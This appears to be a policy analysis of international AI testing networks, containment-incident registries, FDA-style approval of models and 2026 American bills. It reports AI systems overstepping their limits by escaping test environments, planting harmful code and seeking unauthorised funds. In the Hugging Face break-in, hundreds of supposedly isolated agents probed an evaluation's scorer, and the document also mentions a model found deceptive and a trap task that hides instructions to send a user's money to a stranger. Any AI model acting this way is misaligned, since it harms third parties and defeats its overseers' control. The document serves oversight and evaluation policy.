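Institutes from ten governments have tried to agree on how to test models through a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", and the network has since worked mostly on method. In July 2026, it finished its first guide to best practice, which covers topics such as choosing a benchmark, drawing out a model's abilities and keeping logs.

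The network has published three joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a pilot in November 2024. In the second, in February 2025, Singapore ran conversational safety tests in ten languages, and a separate part covered cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested agents, and the United States did not take part. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise.

In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. For the fraud and leaks work, staff adapted 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them into eight languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. Two models acted as agents, two others judged their actions, and people checked the judgements.

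The larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. A fail did not always mean that an agent had done harm, because the testers also failed agents that refused an innocent request or could not work the tools. In English, the agents could not carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. With 156 tasks and a single run in each language, chance could also move a score by about eight percentage points in either direction. Seah and colleagues acknowledged these limits and treated the methods, not the scores, as the main result.

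The disagreements between testers are more informative, because a threshold of 20% means little if two competent testers can record different results for the same run. The better AI judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. People also disagreed with one another on questions such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some annotators preferred to pass or fail unclear cases, while others more often marked them as impossible to judge.

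The cybersecurity results were steadier. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models and varied one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most, which supports writing the exact test into a standard. Randomness in word choice also mattered, but for only one model.

For most of the third exercise's tasks on fraud and leaks, though, a single institute ran the models and the others marked the output, so only the marking was checked. Baek and colleagues' study, published in June 2026, comes closer to replication. Korea and Singapore agreed on 12 routine office tasks, such as handling a refund or welcoming a new employee, and each built its own environment and ran the agents itself. None of the three agents completed every task correctly and safely. The institutes also recorded how often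 an agent failed before it reached the risky step, since an agent that fails to send an email has no chance to leak a password in it.

The division of labour also affects whose dangers the tests cover. Adan and colleagues coded every member's role and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise and marked the results in Kiswahili, but Singapore's team ran the tasks and set the scoring method. The AI judges were least reliable in Kiswahili and two Indian languages, Telugu and Hindi. India has no institute in the network, and the Kenyans who could best spot errors in Kiswahili had little control over the judges. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

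### Britain's early access

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies, but these agreements do not guarantee it access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

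Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* explains that the Americans wanted to secure their own systems before sharing a model that might find vulnerabilities in them. That reason deserves some weight, but there is little time before a release. If the American tests took six of the eight weeks in the hospital example, the British would have two.

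The Trump administration lifted the block on 11 October, according to CNA. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name all of them, so it is unclear whether they include Mythos 5.1. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

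Britain is a close ally with the best-funded institute of its kind, and the companies had been willing to work with it. An international panel would have a weaker claim, particularly with a government that voted against the UN's scientific panel. The panel would therefore need consent from a company's government as well as from the company.

### Tests that cause incidents

Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities have to give a model the chance to use them. In the summer of 2026, models escaped from test environments at several companies. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that one model placed harmful code in a software repository and tried to reach money it had no authority to use. The center expects more escapes, because AI is improving much faster than computer security.

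On 13 October, scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about these events. The signatories, 463 according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks to start by "air gapping" the models, or cutting them off from outside networks. They also want an international body to set standards for connecting such models to the internet more safely. Developers would have to report security incidents involving a containment failure to this body, which would track the incidents and eventually make them public.

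Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA reports his view that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. The signatories partly agree, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. But his view is hardly an objection to their proposal, since engineers usually deal with such failures by setting shared standards and keeping a record of what went wrong. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, objects on other grounds, telling Reuters that the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI. But the law mainly covers models on the European market, and several of the escapes happened during companies' own tests.

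Air gaps would make external testing harder. Foreign institutes often test models over the internet, which they could not do with an air-gapped model. They would have to send staff to the company's site or persuade the company to install a copy in the institutes' own secure facilities. An air gap also rules out testing how an agent behaves on the live web, where many customers will use it. The letter seems to allow for these problems, since it treats air gapping as the starting point until better methods exist.

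### How a registry would work

The signatories left most of the registry's details open. A registry needs a definition of an incident, a list of those who must report, deadlines, and a rule about publication.

The definition of an incident should include near misses, such as an agent that gets out of its test environment but affects nothing outside it. If the definition covers only events that hurt somebody, the registry will stay almost empty until the kind of accident it is meant to prevent happens. A useful entry would record the model involved, its task, which safeguard failed, how long the failure went unnoticed, and what the developer changed afterwards.

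Developers, outside evaluators, cloud companies and victims should all report incidents. A developer may not know that its agent has left the test network, and a victim can see the break-in but may not know whose agent was responsible. In September 2026, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. A registry could have combined Australia's report with OpenAI's, and other governments could have checked their own websites for the same attack.

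Existing rules suggest workable deadlines for reporting incidents. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents, but 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An international registry could ask for a short notice within two or three days and a full account within a month. The first notice would often contain errors, so the registry should let developers correct it without penalty.

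Deciding what to publish, and when, is harder because the signatories want the registry to serve both learning and accountability. People report their mistakes more freely when nobody will punish them. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. But the public has an interest in knowing which company let its agents attack someone else's computers. One compromise would protect companies that report promptly from fines, though not from being named, and heavily penalise those that conceal an incident. Governments would see the reports at once. The public would see them after the developer had repaired the weakness, or at a fixed deadline if the repair took longer.

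Companies that monitor their agents closely will find and report more incidents to a registry than careless ones, and the total will rise as people use more agents. Without a measure of use, such as hours of agent activity, the registry couldn't show whether AI was becoming safer. But it would still show which causes recur. If five companies' agents escaped through the same kind of fault, a standards body would know to write a rule about that fault first.

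### A laboratory of its own, or a check on national institutes

A panel with its own laboratory could test every company's models in the same way, on behalf of countries that have no institute. It would also be expensive: AISI spends about £66 million a year, according to Reporter, while the UN's scientific panel depends on voluntary money from four donors. The laboratory would recruit from the same small group of specialists as the national institutes, which already cannot test everything. France's institute advises evaluators short of time or staff to ask first which results would change a decision, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The laboratory would also have to be in some country, whose government could decide what came in. If a model escaped from the laboratory, the panel itself would be responsible for an incident.

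The panel could instead commission tests from national institutes and check their work. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes a somewhat similar international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities and eventually audit safety rules across countries. The panel would choose the question, write the procedure, and ask two institutes to run it separately. It would then compare their logs and publish any disagreement. The panel could also keep a set of test questions secret, as Scale AI did with the 600-question chemistry test it built with the American institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

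Having a second institute test a model helps only if the two institutes make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they use the same software, instructions and AI judge, that figure could be close to 20%, and the second test would increase confidence in the result without catching much more. The panel should therefore set a common question and scoring method but let each institute build its own test environment, as Korea and Singapore did.

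Commissioning does not solve the problem of access. If the United States lets only its own institute test a model, the panel will have one result that it cannot check. National institutes also have national interests. The American centre said in February 2026 that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026), and any government might prefer not to publish a bad result about its leading company. The panel would need the right to read the logs and to say publicly when an institute refuses.

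Commissioning is still the better way to start, because the institutes already have the staff, the secure rooms and some agreements with companies. The panel should add a small technical team that can rerun a sample of the tests. Reading someone else's logs will not reveal a badly chosen task or a tool that never worked, and a team that never runs models will gradually lose the skill to spot these problems. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. If the panel's team had computers to lend, Kenya could run its own fraud tasks and decide how to score them.

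## Approving models before release

Geoffrey Hinton compares the approval he wants for AI models to drug approval. In October 2026, he said on a podcast that drug companies must convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, which takes "about a billion dollars worth of work". He called this the very least we should have for AI, according to Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*. In a Guardian interview on 3 November, he said companies should give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm, as Tom's Guide reports.

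At present, companies decide for themselves when a model is ready. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* notes that OpenAI held back a new model in the autumn after tests found it deceptive and inclined to exceed its instructions. That was presumably the right decision, but nobody outside the company could have forced it. Hinton does not expect such restraint to last. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reports that he asked the Guardian whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on their own packets, and argued that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". Booth's *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) reports that Hinton also expects smaller disasters, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems, possibly within a year or so.

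Hinton's main example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. He says it taught us not to release a product first and sue the maker afterwards. A West German company began selling the drug in 1957, and it injured some 10,000 babies around the world. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence, which supports Hinton's point. But she was worried about nerve damage in adults, and doctors in other countries discovered the birth defects while she waited. Her caution protected Americans from a harm that nobody had tested for, but only because other countries had released the drug first. If every country made AI developers wait, none could learn from another's early experience.

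### What approval adds to testing

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that an approval authority's power to demand tests and its power to refuse a release reinforce each other. The regulator can dictate how a company runs the tests because the company needs the results to win approval. The company also has a reason to behave well with the regulator because it will need approval for later products, and an AI company that releases a model every few months would need approval very often.

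Requiring approval can also produce knowledge that nobody would otherwise pay for. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the industry, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Much of what a safety panel would like to know about AI models is unknown because AI companies lack a similar reason to find out.

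The FDA took decades to acquire these powers. Under a 1906 law, the American government could only inspect and remove drugs already on the market. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works was not required until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think that the conditions for approving AI models may not exist yet, mainly because the rules would be hard to enforce and because there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They expect regulators to learn some of what they need from lighter rules, but acknowledge that the worst harms might occur before regulators have learned it.

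The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more confident. Its discussion paper *Safe before sale* (2023) applies lessons from the FDA to foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. According to Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons*, the paper draws mainly on the FDA's rules for high-risk medical devices and suggests safeguards at each stage of the supply chain. Devices are a better comparison than drugs in one respect. Manufacturers revise them and update their software, so the FDA has had to decide how much a device can change before it needs new approval.

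### Coverage and notice

The first step is to define which models need approval. This is easy in medicine, because a molecule stays the same whoever sells it. AI models keep changing after the first test, and Carpenter and Ezell found no clear point at which a modified model becomes a new one.

The FRONTIER Act, an American bill, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to build, including any later training by the same developer (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). A company therefore could not stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. But the count misses important changes that need little computation, such as giving a model access to a bank account. A better rule would also require a new review whenever a change raises a model's test results by more than a set margin.

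Next, the developer notifies the authority, preferably before training starts. Drug companies can hardly run secret trials, because hospitals, ethics boards and funders all know about them, but an AI company can run a thousand tests over a weekend and report only the ten best. So its notice should list the tests it plans to run, and its later application should report the results of all of them. If a developer doesn't notify the authority, its cloud provider may still reveal the training run. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the largest runs need so much computing power that cloud providers could notice them.

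### The evidence file

The developer would submit its file about eight weeks before the planned release. For an attack on a hospital network, like those the institutes already test for, the file would give the model's success rate with its filters off, how often attackers got past the filters, and how the company stops thieves from copying the model. It should also include every failed test and every escape or near miss during development.

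Hinton's standard also requires evidence of benefit, and AI companies have little of it. AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024) points out that the FDA evaluates safety and efficacy together, while AI policy has concentrated on harm and rarely examined whether products do what companies claim. Efficacy is harder to test for a general-purpose model than for a drug aimed at one disease, because the model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer has not thought of. The AI Now Institute concluded that the FDA's approach fits particular applications better than the models they are built on.

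An authority could reduce the problem by asking the developer to name a dozen major uses and show the improvement over models already on sale. This would underestimate the benefits by leaving out unforeseen ones. It would also leave out unforeseen harms, and there is no reason to think the two errors cancel.

Independent testers then repeat the most important tests and add some that the developer has not seen. The developer can fund this work without paying the testers directly. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, whether or not it approves the drug. Carpenter and Ezell note that the experiments needed for approval cost much more than the decision itself.

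### What 300,000 clean trials would prove

Hinton's demand for statistical evidence sounds modest, and for some harms it is. Since n clean runs put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a developer who claims a rate below 1 in 100,000 needs

n ≈ 3 / 0.00001 = 300,000 trials

A thousand copies of a model working at once could complete about 300,000 hour-long trials in under two weeks. No drug company could test on that scale. Late-stage drug trials usually include between 300 and 3,000 patients, and if none of 3,000 patients develops liver failure, the company can conclude only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Drug regulators have always approved products without knowing their rarest effects, so they keep collecting reports of side effects after approval.

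A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 200,000, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a failure. After one failure, the developer needs about 474,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim. The authority would have to set the number of trials beforehand, or companies would keep testing until they got a passing result.

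Trials cannot feasibly show that a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is low enough. A model that handles a million tasks a day will do a billion in under three years. To keep the chance of a single disaster over that time below 1%, the rate per task has to be below 1 in 100 billion. Showing this would take 300 billion trials without a disaster, which is 300 times the number of tasks the model would do in that time.

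The calculation also fails for deliberate misuse, because the formula assumes that trials resemble use. Suppose that one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards. Random testing would suggest a failure rate of one in a million, but an attacker searches until she finds the wording that works, then uses it every time and perhaps posts it online. The failure rate among attackers is then close to 100%.

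Novel harms are the hardest to assess, because nobody can count failures of a kind they have not thought of. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with drugs, where regulators know to check the liver and have decades of data on what they will find. Testing AI models is more like the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, which were competently run but included no scenario with a severe enough fall in house prices.

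An authority also learns less from repeated trials of a model than from those of a drug, because a drug trial with 3,000 patients tests the drug on 3,000 different bodies. If a model has a hidden fault that appears only in a certain situation, or if it recognises that it is being tested, 300,000 similar tasks may all fail to reveal the fault.

The authority should ask for statistics on frequent, accidental failures, such as wrong drug doses or deleted files, and for different evidence on other risks. For misuse, it could ask whether the model can do the dangerous task at all when skilled testers try to make it do so. If the model can, the authority could hire experts to attack the safeguards and report how many expert hours it took to get past them. A finding that four experts failed in 500 hours, for example, would help an official more than acceptable answers to a million easy questions,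 though it is not a probability.

### The decision

Hinton's phrase "more good than harm" amounts to a rule. Approve the model if

B > p × H

where B is the expected benefit of release, p is the probability of serious harm and H is the size of that harm. All three have to be measured against what would happen without the release. If a rival model with the same abilities is already on sale, both the benefit and the added danger are small.

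Suppose releasing a model to everyone would bring $2 billion in benefits in a year but create a 0.4% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Releasing it only to vetted hospitals and security teams would bring less benefit but much less danger.

| Option | Benefit | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | $2 billion | 0.4% | $4 billion | −$2 billion |
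| Release to vetted users | $0.8 billion | 0.02% | $0.2 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An authority should be able to choose the option in the middle row, because one that could only approve or refuse a general release would refuse this model and lose $0.6 billion of benefit.

The rule is simple, but p is very hard to estimate. In the example, general release is worthwhile if p is below 0.2%. If the evidence allows anything from 0.01% to 1%, the expected harm is somewhere between $100 million and $10 billion, and the rule gives no answer. Hinton's own estimates of the danger do not help, since he has described them as "gut feelings" that nobody has a good way to check, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*

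The outcome in such cases depends on who bears the burden of proof, and most of the disagreement about approval is over who should bear it. Under approval, the developer has to show that p is below 0.2%, so it can't release the model generally while the range of uncertainty is wide. If officials could act only when they can prove a danger, the developer could release the model on the same evidence.

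If H is the end of humanity and someone gives it an unlimited value, p × H exceeds any benefit even when p is tiny, and the authority could never approve anything. Carpenter and Ezell warn against this kind of reasoning because anyone can imagine a horrific result. The authority could require at least a description of how the model's measured abilities could lead to the disaster. That would allow it to approve some models, but it would sometimes miss a path to disaster that nobody had described.

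### Conditions, appeals and withdrawal

A decision may come with conditions on who can use the model, for what, and for how long. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, suggests first giving access to the people who defend critical infrastructure, so that they can repair their systems before attackers get the model. It also calls for every decision to have a time limit.

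The time limit is important because approval would rest on indirect evidence. The FDA now approves many drugs on evidence such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Test scores for AI would be similarly indirect, with success on a mock network standing in for attacks on actual hospitals. Approving on such evidence makes sense if somebody checks later, but companies often do not. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies, or 31%. Once a product is on sale, its maker has little reason to look for problems. An AI developer would have a strong reason to look if its approval expired after six months unless it had delivered the promised data.

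A company whose model fails should get written reasons and a quick appeal to experts who took no part in the first decision. The model would stay unreleased during the appeal. People who fear harm from an approved model should be able to appeal too, or the authority will hear complaints only from companies.

Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when the authority misses its deadline. When Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, a drug could go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected, and she had to keep declaring the application incomplete to restart the 60-day period. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962. An AI law should not allow automatic approval either, but it could require a late authority to return the fee and explain the delay publicly.

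After release, the developer would report incidents and changes in how people use the model, and the authority could tighten its conditions or withdraw approval. A model that runs on its developer's computers is easier to recall than a drug, because the company can switch it off everywhere within hours, while pills stay in people's homes for years. The column *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* (2026) nevertheless opposes drug-style governance for AI. The greater difficulty is that hospitals and banks may depend on the model by the time it is recalled, so the conditions should require the developer to keep an older approved version ready.

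Developers also update models constantly, and fully reviewing each update would be impractical. Since 2022, American law has let medical device manufacturers get advance approval for a written plan of changes, and they need no new application as long as they follow the plan. An AI developer could get the same permission for updates that fix faults or improve refusals. Adding tools or training the model further would require repeating at least the main tests.

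### Delay

The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug within ten months of accepting the application, and on a priority drug within six. The application follows years of trials, and most drugs that enter human testing fail, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) notes. Models that reach the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index stay there for a median of about seven weeks. The lead could therefore change six times during a ten-month review, which lasts about 43 weeks.

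This comparison shows that the drug timetable is impossible for AI, but it doesn't rule out approval. A model, like a drug, is still useful after a better one arrives. An eight-week review delays each model but doesn't reduce the number released each year, provided that the authority has enough staff to review several at once. In the example above, that delay would cost about $0.3 billion, so the review would be worth it if it reduced the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster by as little as 0.03 percentage points.

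Critics doubt that a review would stay at eight weeks. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* asks who defines safety and how long proving it takes, and argues that the FDA's caution causes unnoticed deaths by delaying treatments that would have helped. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, shares part of this worry. In his memo, he cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after Europeans and Asians began using it. The critics are right that officials have an incentive to delay, because a legislature will make them explain why they approved a disastrous model but not why they delayed a useful one.

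A legislature can partly correct this bias by requiring the authority to publish the estimated harm from each delay along with the estimated risk. Fixed deadlines would also help, but any serious review will sometimes delay a good product.

Delay also matters more if only one country imposes it, since its companies would lose customers to foreign rivals. Carpenter and Ezell offer a hopeful precedent from drug regulation. European countries long had weaker rules than the United States, but they moved towards the American standard rather than into the race to the bottom that many economists would have predicted. Many observers now consider Europe's rules stricter. The change took decades, however, and drugs do less harm across borders than a dangerous model could.

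### Large firms and open weights

A $50 million review would be a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing, but it could put a smaller rival out of business. If each model required the billion dollars' worth of work that Hinton mentions, only a handful of AI developers could continue. Established companies would also keep selling their approved models while a newcomer waited for its first decision.

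Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work partly because of market concentration. A regulator can watch a dozen large firms with compliance departments much more easily than a thousand small laboratories. A government that wants both competition and approval will therefore have to subsidize small developers, for instance by charging fees in proportion to revenue and letting small developers use public test facilities. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models and would need their own approval only if they changed a model substantially.

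Models with open weights are harder to approve safely. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can then withdraw the model, limit who uses it, or stop people from training away its refusals. The authority couldn't use these measures to correct a mistaken approval, so it would have to get the decision right the first time.

The authority should judge a model whose weights will be published as if it had no safeguards, and assume that people will improve it after release. It could approve a model as a hosted service but reject the same model for download. One sensible approach would be to let a developer offer the model as a service for a year, then publish the weights if the record is good. Supporters of open models would object that researchers need the weights to find faults, which the authority could partly address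 by giving selected researchers earlier access. These rules would not stop a developer in a country without them from publishing a similar model.

### Whether release is the right gate

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began with a model OpenAI had not released. It also reports that, according to OpenAI, an evaluation had prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. METR investigated the break-in and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

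Approval before release would not have prevented this incident, which Hinton cites when he argues for approval. The model was not on sale, and OpenAI was testing it for dangerous abilities, as an approval authority would have required. A strict authority that demanded more such tests might even have increased the risk.

Two years earlier, Carpenter and Ezell had noted that an unreleased model can do harm, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, because thieves can steal the model and its developer can use it. They asked whether governments should require approval for large training runs or for operating the data centres where companies keep the models.

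Hinton's short version of the FDA's procedure leaves out an earlier step. Before an American company first gives a new drug to people, it must send the FDA its plan and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. The same rule would suit tests in which AI agents try to break into computers. The developer would submit its plan for containing the agents, and the authority would check that they could not get out of the test machines. A company that wanted to use a new model for its own research would also submit a plan, because some of the most consequential uses of AI may be internal, such as speeding up the development of its successors.

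If companies needed approval at an earlier stage, the authority would have to monitor what they do internally, which is much harder than noticing a product launch. And if every dangerous test needed permission, a company might run fewer of them and learn less about its model. The authority could reduce the paperwork by approving a test facility once, then letting the company run any test there within agreed limits.

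### The American drafts of 2026

American politicians have produced several drafts since the summer, which differ most on who has to prove what. Sexton's August memo is the closest to Hinton's proposal. Before releasing a frontier model in the United States, a company would need an independent reviewer to judge whether it was safe to release, and a model that failed could not go on sale. The reviewer would be either the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American safety institute, or a government-licensed private auditor. Sexton sees faults in both options. A White House could misuse CAISI's power for political ends, as he suspects the White House did in June when it suspended access to one of Anthropic's models. Private auditors might approve whatever their clients send them, because the clients pay. Under either plan, he wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million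 a year, several times its current budget.

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, would instead let large developers release models without prior approval. They would publish a risk-management plan, undergo yearly audits, and issue a report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, according to BillTrack50. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final one would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed, according to PolicyRisk. Wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

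These powers are strong, and they could apply to a case like Hugging Face because they cover development and internal use. But the government would have to prove the danger. Given the wide uncertainty in the example above, the Secretary probably could not call the risk imminent, and the release would go ahead. Sexton similarly criticizes the bill for never requiring anyone to judge before release whether a model should be blocked.

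Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which would let the government block a model that it determined to be at imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. The 50-person threshold is low for a bill about catastrophes, but the government would again have to show that the risk was imminent. The bill also wouldn't cover harm from novel causes.

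Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The bill would probably not cover the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, because it applies only to systems that companies offer to others and excludes "structured testing" from its definition of an incident. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to accelerate AI research, and if meeting that criterion alone were enough, the ban would cover models that companies already use.

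| Draft | Before release | When the government can stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way's vetting | An independent finding that the model is safe | When the model fails the review | Think-tank proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | A published report, but no consent | On a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee; its sponsor is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's bill | Tests and published findings | On a finding of imminent risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion | Company draft, shown to lawmakers |
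| AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to shut the system down | After a covered incident | In a House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A federal agency must exist first | Automatically, until then | Introduced in both houses |

None of them is law. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary, but not the full text, of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version includes audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

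Lieu hopes to pass his bill before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats hold both houses but lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump. His administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight. All five drafts would also leave the decision with the American government or with auditors it licenses, although most of the people who would use the models, or be harmed by their failures, live in other countries.

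## Who could give an international body binding power

An international authority could give those people a say, but a panel of experts can't stop a release on its own. It has no courts and can't fine anyone. If it finds a model too dangerous to sell, the finding takes effect only where a government with power over the company or one of its markets has agreed to enforce it.

Governments can give an international body binding power through a treaty that delegates decisions to it. They can also pass national laws that attach consequences to the body's findings. A parliament could, for example, forbid hospitals to use any model that the body has found unsafe. One country can do this without waiting for others, though its law covers only its own market.

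A treaty binds only the states that join it, and joining can take years. In the United States, joining normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. American courts may also decline to enforce decisions that a treaty's members make later. After the United States joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, the members set conditions for using the pesticide methyl bromide. In 2006, a federal appeals court ruled that the conditions were political commitments, not law that American judges could enforce. Congress would probably have to pass a statute to give an AI authority's decisions legal force in the United States, and opponents would challenge the statute as an unconstitutional transfer of power.

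The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind all members without their individual consent. In 2004, it required all states to pass laws against supplying nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. It could in principle do something similar for dangerous AI models, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution.

### Direct international licensing

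Under direct licensing, states negotiate a treaty that creates an authority and defines which models it covers. Each member then makes it illegal to release such a model at home without a licence. Developers apply to the authority for one licence instead of applying separately in, say, thirty countries, and national regulators and courts punish anyone who ignores the authority's decisions.

Governments have rarely delegated this kind of power. One exception is the International Seabed Authority, which decides who may explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond national waters and has signed about 30 exploration contracts. The United States never joined the treaty that established it, and in April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits for the same seabed under a 1980 American law. The American subsidiary of a Canadian mining company applied within days. An AI authority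 without the United States would be in a worse position, because many of the companies it would license are American.

The authority's staff would also come from many countries and need close access to unreleased models. Governments worried about theft would be reluctant to allow that.

### Certifying states

Jurisdictional certification avoids the problem of access. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states and leave companies to national regulators. The IAIO would cover all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence.

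States would agree on minimum standards, and each would write them into its own law and appoint a regulator. A state that could not afford enough inspectors could use the IAIO's. The IAIO would then check whether each state met the standards. Certified states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and stop selling specialised chips to those states.

After a transition period, a state might need to have these trade restrictions in its own law to keep its certificate. Sanctions often fail because each government prefers to let others bear the cost. Under this rule, a government that kept buying from uncertified states would lose access to certified markets. Trager and colleagues point out that the rule reverses the usual problem, since states would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing it.

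The plan still depends on somebody being willing to give a powerful state a failing assessment. It is partly modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering and lists those that fall short, so that foreign banks treat them with more suspicion. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but over the next two years it did not put Russia on either of its lists, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

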